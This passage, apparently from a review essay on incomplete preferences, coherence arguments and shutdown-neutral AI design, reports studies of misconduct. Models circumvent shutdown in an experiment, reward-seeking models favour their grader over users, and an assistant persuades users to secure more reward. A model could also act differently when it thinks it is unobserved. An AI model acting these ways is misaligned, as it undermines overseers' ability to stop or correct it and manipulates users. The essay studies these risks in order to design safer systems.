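The migrant's case shows why this step matters. Suppose the migrant will pick arbitrarily between staying either way and leaving either way. If they treat their own pick as a 50-50 event, the expected utilities are 8.025 and 7.025, the same as for the coin, and leaving only for the $100 is better on both functions. If they refuse to put a probability on their pick, they can only compare each plan separately with leaving only for the $100. Neither plan is worse on both functions, so they have no reason to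 rule out either.

Gillen replied that Thornley had started assigning such probabilities, as he does in the pepperoni lottery above, and that an agent's future actions are events in the world like any others. Gillen allowed that the money pump might fail for agents whose beliefs aren't ordinary probabilities. Xuan offered no argument in the thread for refusing to assign the probabilities, and the refusal is hard to defend for AI systems that choose by random sampling, because anyone can run such a system many times and count what it does. Xuan's suggestion about planning ahead is more promising, because an agent avoids the loss without a complete ranking if it settles on one undominated plan and doesn't leave the choice to chance.

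### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Xuan turned to Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) for a formal version of that suggestion, though they said they weren't completely sure it worked. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen has the agent compare whole plans, each specifying what to do at every point it might reach. The agent discards any plan it likes strictly less than another, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may pick any of the rest. If it later reconsiders and finds several continuations acceptable, it avoids those that were worse than an available alternative when it made its earlier choice.

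Petersen proves that such an agent never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to uncertainty for agents that reason backward from the end of a decision problem. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent discards the plan that ends with mushroom and may choose either of the others. An agent that doesn't know about the pepperoni may still keep the mushroom and regret it. But Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy.

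The remaining worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent following DSM will end up behaving just like one with complete preferences. The migrant has four fixed plans, and DSM rules out one of them: leaving only when the $100 is *not* on offer. No complete ranking that favors more money would produce that plan. Each of the other three fits such a ranking, so a utility maximizer could have carried out any of them.

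Petersen replies that what an agent does is different from what its preferences require. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off toward the hay. From then on its path is predictable, but it could just as well have gone for the water. Petersen also has formal results for agents that discover new options as they go. If the options fall into separate classes and can be compared only within a class, the agent may learn to insist on the best option in each class. But its choice among those best options stays open, however many decisions it faces.

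Wentworth was not persuaded, and wrote in a comment on Petersen's post that DSM "just frontloads all the trammelling," because the agent acts as if its preferences were complete from the moment it picks a plan. Gillen similarly told Xuan that if designers would be happy with any of several complete sets of preferences, they could pick one and build it in, and that DSM only lets the AI make that arbitrary choice just before it starts acting. Xuan conceded that it might be possible to represent a DSM agent as having complete preferences once it has committed to a plan, but thought those preferences would have to rank something other than courses of events.

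Petersen has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether competence requires complete preferences. The agent avoids every loss it can foresee, even though it starts with no ranking of the plans it may choose. Wentworth and Gillen are asking instead whether the missing ranking affects behavior. It may not within a single known decision problem, but it can over many separate ones. For example, an agent might take water over improved hay one day and ordinary hay over water the next, which an agent with fixed, complete preferences would never do. But the more of its future the agent covers with one plan, the fewer such inconsistencies will remain.

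Gillen also objected that Xuan and co-authors were wrong to describe Petersen as formalizing Thornley's argument. Gillen believed that an agent following Thornley's Caprice Rule would sometimes end a single-sweetening pump with the unimproved option, which no utility maximizer would do, and that an agent following Petersen's rule, DSM, would not. Xuan admitted that they hadn't been aware of this difference when writing the paper, but still thought DSM generalized the Caprice Rule. Gillen later withdrew the objection after realizing it rested on a misreading of one of Thornley's comments. The paper was therefore not in error on this point, but the complaint about trammelling applies to Thornley's rule as much as to Petersen's.

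A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* had already made a similar complaint to Thornley, describing the Caprice Rule as a lazy way of completing one's preferences, one decision at a time. He agreed that the agent's preferences move in that direction, but said they would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. It troubled him more that the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences. It has no incentive to close its gaps, or to keep them open, since turning a gap into a strict preference doesn't make it do anything it currently disprefers. Thornley wrote that he was still looking for a way around this.

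## What follows for AI risk and AI design

Xuan and co-authors' other two objections, about how much computation maximizing expected utility takes and how little we can predict from coherence, would hold even if rationality required complete preferences.

### The cost of exact maximization

Suppose a foundation must decide which of 40 projects to fund. If the value of each project doesn't depend on the others, the foundation only has to make 40 separate judgments. But if the projects can help or hinder one another in any combination, it may have to compare 2⁴⁰ possible portfolios, which is more than a trillion, and each extra project doubles that number.

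Xuan and co-authors cite a 2022 result by Camara about which utility functions let an agent efficiently compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent can do this in polynomial time for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the hard cases, the agent can either approximately maximize its utility and violate the axioms somewhere, or obey the axioms and give up on getting even close to the best result by its original utility function.

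The second option shows that an approximate maximizer can perform better than a perfectly coherent system. A developer who selects AI systems for their results would then have reason to prefer the approximate maximizer.

But Xuan and co-authors acknowledge that the objection would no longer hold if advanced AI had enough resources to solve the relevant problems in practice. Yudkowsky had also conceded earlier that real machines will be incoherent somewhere, and claimed only that people won't be able to spot it. And an AI that only approximates expected utility maximization could still be dangerous, just as the best chess programs beat every human without computing perfect play.

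### What coherence predicts

The other objection is that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a simple construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

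A utility function can score an agent 1 at every step for whatever it does, and score any other behavior less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function, and so does one that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Even Yudkowsky's diner, who pays a cent to end up with the same slice of pizza, could have wanted exactly that sequence of events.

This is compatible with Xuan's first objection, that a rational agent may not fit any utility function, because the two claims concern different kinds of outcome. If outcomes are things like pizzas or states of the world, the axioms rule out some behavior, but an agent with preferential gaps can violate them without loss. If outcomes are whole histories, every agent whose history determines its actions fits some utility function, but knowing this does not help predict what the agent will do. A defender of the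 coherence argument needs a reason to expect agents to have utility functions over the first kind of outcome, and Shah sees no reason to assume that they will.

Shah denies only that intelligence by itself implies having goals. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence may make some behaviors much more likely even if it rules none out, and that this likelihood is what matters. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's actions, but the agent's actual preferences may still conflict. If they do, the agent and its makers have a reason to change them, and more coherent rivals may outcompete the agent.

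Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. Some utility function fits these purchases, but if the assistant just wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has reason to change. Grace expects it to keep much the same goals and waste less in pursuing them, rather than come to want that exact series of purchases. So greater coherence should usually make an agent pursue its goals more forcefully.

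Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The argument is still a good answer to anyone who uses Shah's construction to dismiss coherence altogether. It is less effective against Xuan, because Grace's clearest case of reform is a creature with no settled preference about trading anywhere between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one. Grace expects it to settle on about 12. But this creature may have a preferential gap, and if it follows the Caprice Rule or DSM, it need not waste any balls and so would not face this pressure to reform.

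### Predicting behavior from training

If expected utility theory predicts so little, researchers need other ways to anticipate what AI will do. Xuan and co-authors suggest several. Mechanistic analyses start from a particular algorithm or training process. Economic and evolutionary analyses are about which systems will sell or spread, so they can apply even if engineers abandon today's methods. For example, economic incentives might favor narrow AI services over general agents. Resource-rational analyses, which Xuan and co-authors consider neglected, cover what a system can achieve with limited computation.

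Recent work on reward-seeking illustrates the mechanistic approach. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that actively reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. This differs from reward-hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. A model might consider faking a result on a coding test, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. That model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as its designers hoped.

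*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another, then checked which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more.

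The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One possible cause of reward-seeking is the variety of tasks in training. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. Working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, unlike a habit that suits only one. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general mathematical framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

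This is evidence for something like Grace's conclusion, and it doesn't rely on money pumps. Training can select for one general aim over many separate habits. But none of this work tests whether a model's preferences are complete or transitive. A model's only goal might also be to score well on its current task, in which case it would have a strong goal during the task and none afterward.

### Are today's systems tools?

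In 2024, Xuan and co-authors wrote that most existing AI systems are best thought of as tools. A route planner runs for a limited time, returns an answer and stops. It can't try to prevent its own shutdown, because it has no representation of itself or of the world it runs in. They suggested that people could perhaps build very powerful AI by combining such bounded tools.

They already saw general-purpose assistants as a possible exception, and the exception has grown. Language models can now operate a computer by clicking, typing and searching, and some act on information about their own shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 leading models solved a list of math problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the researchers told the models that running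 the command again would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering questions between 88% and 95% of the time.

A prompt asking the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophic situations, because it covers a single harmless task and most of the 13 models showed little resistance.

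He is right about that, but the experiment undermines the idea that current systems are safe because they can't represent their own shutdown. It doesn't show that the models have a general goal of survival, since the researchers had told them to finish a task, and that goal is enough to explain what they did. But this means even tools can be risky. A goal confined to one task can still give a capable system a reason to resist interruption until the task is done.

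### Why changing the reward with the context is not enough

Xuan and co-authors want general-purpose assistants to keep the useful features of tools. People use a tool for one purpose at a time and don't want it to influence what they use it for next. Xuan and co-authors also want AI to respect gaps in people's preferences. A system that ranks every career or form of society might steer people toward the one it ranks highest before they have made up their minds.

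An obvious design is to give the assistant a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world, s, and on the current context, c, such as the user's latest instruction. The user changes c, and the assistant's goal changes with it. But an assistant that operates across many contexts may care about its total reward over all of them:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The contexts are now part of what the assistant maximizes, so it has an incentive to enter the ones that give it the most utility and stay in them.

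Suppose an assistant works for ten steps, earning 1 point for each step of formatting text and 0.2 for each step of fixing bugs (the numbers here are made up). Its user will probably ask for five steps of each, but there is a 10% chance that the user will ask only for formatting. The assistant can raise that chance to 90% by using its first step, which then earns nothing, to persuade the user to stick to formatting.

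| Assistant's choice | Total if five steps of each | Total if formatting only | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Persuade the user | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |

The assistant chooses persuasion, even though it wastes a step whichever work the assistant ends up doing. Shutdown is an extreme case of the same problem, since it switches the assistant to a context where it never receives any reward.

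### Local completeness

Xuan and co-authors propose local completeness as a remedy. They define a schedule as a list of contexts and the times when each takes effect. The assistant completely ranks all the courses of events that share a schedule, so it still tries to do each job well. It has a preferential gap between courses of events with different schedules.

In the example, the assistant can now compare totals only within a column of the table. Persuading the user scores one point lower in both columns, so the assistant does not try to persuade them, however much persuasion would change the odds.

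The proposal generalizes one by Thornley, who wants agents to have preferences only between sequences of events in which they shut down after the same number of steps. He has proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts like a utility maximizer that ignores how likely each shutdown time is. It therefore won't give anything up to change when it shuts down.

Making the assistant indifferent between schedules would be much more fragile than giving it a preferential gap, because any small improvement to one schedule would give the assistant a reason to pursue it. In this proposal, the gap remains however large the improvement is.

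### Gillen's lucky and unlucky agent

Gillen told Xuan that local completeness would fail if the AI could make even weak commitments about its own future behavior. In his example, an agent has a 90% chance of good luck and a 10% chance of bad luck. It learns which it got, then either shuts itself down or carries on. It prefers carrying on after good luck (L) to carrying on after bad luck (U), and has a preferential gap between shutdown (S) and each of these outcomes.

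Suppose the agent shuts itself down half the time by default, whatever its luck. It could instead shut down always after bad luck and 44.4% of the time after good luck. Its overall chance of shutdown would then be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444, which is still 50%.

| Plan | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down half the time regardless | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always after bad luck, 44.4% after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

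The second plan moves five percentage points from U to L and changes nothing else. Gillen argued that an agent following Thornley's rule would choose it, and that one following DSM would commit to it in advance. He added that the example works the same way when a human is at the button and the agent can press or disconnect it.

Xuan said they would think about the example and replied that Thornley already discusses such cases as "managing the news" and acknowledges them as a limitation. The name fits because the agent improves the average of the runs that continue by ending the bad ones, without making any run go better. An investment firm can improve its record in much the same way by closing its worst funds.

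That reply concedes the problem without solving it. The gap removes the agent's reason to change how often it shuts down, but it still has a reason to control when it shuts down. People need a shutdown button to work when they press it, including when things are going well from the agent's point of view. The same trick would bring back context manipulation, since an assistant could encourage its user to switch tasks whenever the current one was going badly.

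Thornley has since described his target as an agent that behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Such an agent would have no reason to follow Gillen's plan, because it would act as if it had no influence over the button. But this target is more demanding than choosing randomly between trajectory lengths.

### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley and colleagues have a method for training these gaps into an agent. They place it in the same environment many times and reduce its reward if it keeps choosing courses of events of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It scores best by choosing a length at random and then pursuing its goal well within that length. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so he counts this random choice as a lack of preference.

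Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares, and achieved near-optimal results on both neutrality about shutdown and usefulness. But he also argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax," a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments for such resistance incomplete.

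The method might also fail on a reward-seeking model, which would work out what its grader rewards and learn to choose lengths at random because doing so scores well. During training, it would look just like a model with preferential gaps. If it later concluded that nobody was grading it, it might stop choosing at random. Gridworld agents are too simple to reason this way, so success with them is weak evidence that the method would work on models that can.

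Xuan and co-authors say that it is still unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale, and that Thornley's training method may not carry over from shutdown to changes of context. They also accept that a globally coherent agent might be safe if it stayed uncertain about which utility function to maximize, or if designers carefully balanced its utilities across contexts. If everyone building powerful AI agreed to keep it bounded and local, engineering incomplete preferences might be unnecessary.

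### Xuan's view of the risk

In 2022, Xuan argued against relying on a centralized AI planner to solve alignment, partly because its task would be computationally intractable. In the 2024 paper, Xuan and co-authors also reject the goal of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity. They want many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role. Although Gillen criticized local completeness, he also thought that separate bounded AIs with separate tasks could work.

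Xuan does not conclude from this that alignment will be easy. In a comment about one of their talks, Xuan said that they mainly criticize existing work on outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective for training. They added that inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue that objective, is still important. The results on reward-seeking concern inner alignment, which agreeing on better norms would not solve.

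A commenter also objected that human rules work only because people with human habits and limitations follow them, and that the same rules would fail in a society of octopuses. Xuan saw some merit in this objection, but thought it might apply strongly only once people had delegated most of the economy to AI. To keep people in charge, Xuan suggested having AI systems mostly propose revisions to existing rules and point out inconsistencies among them.
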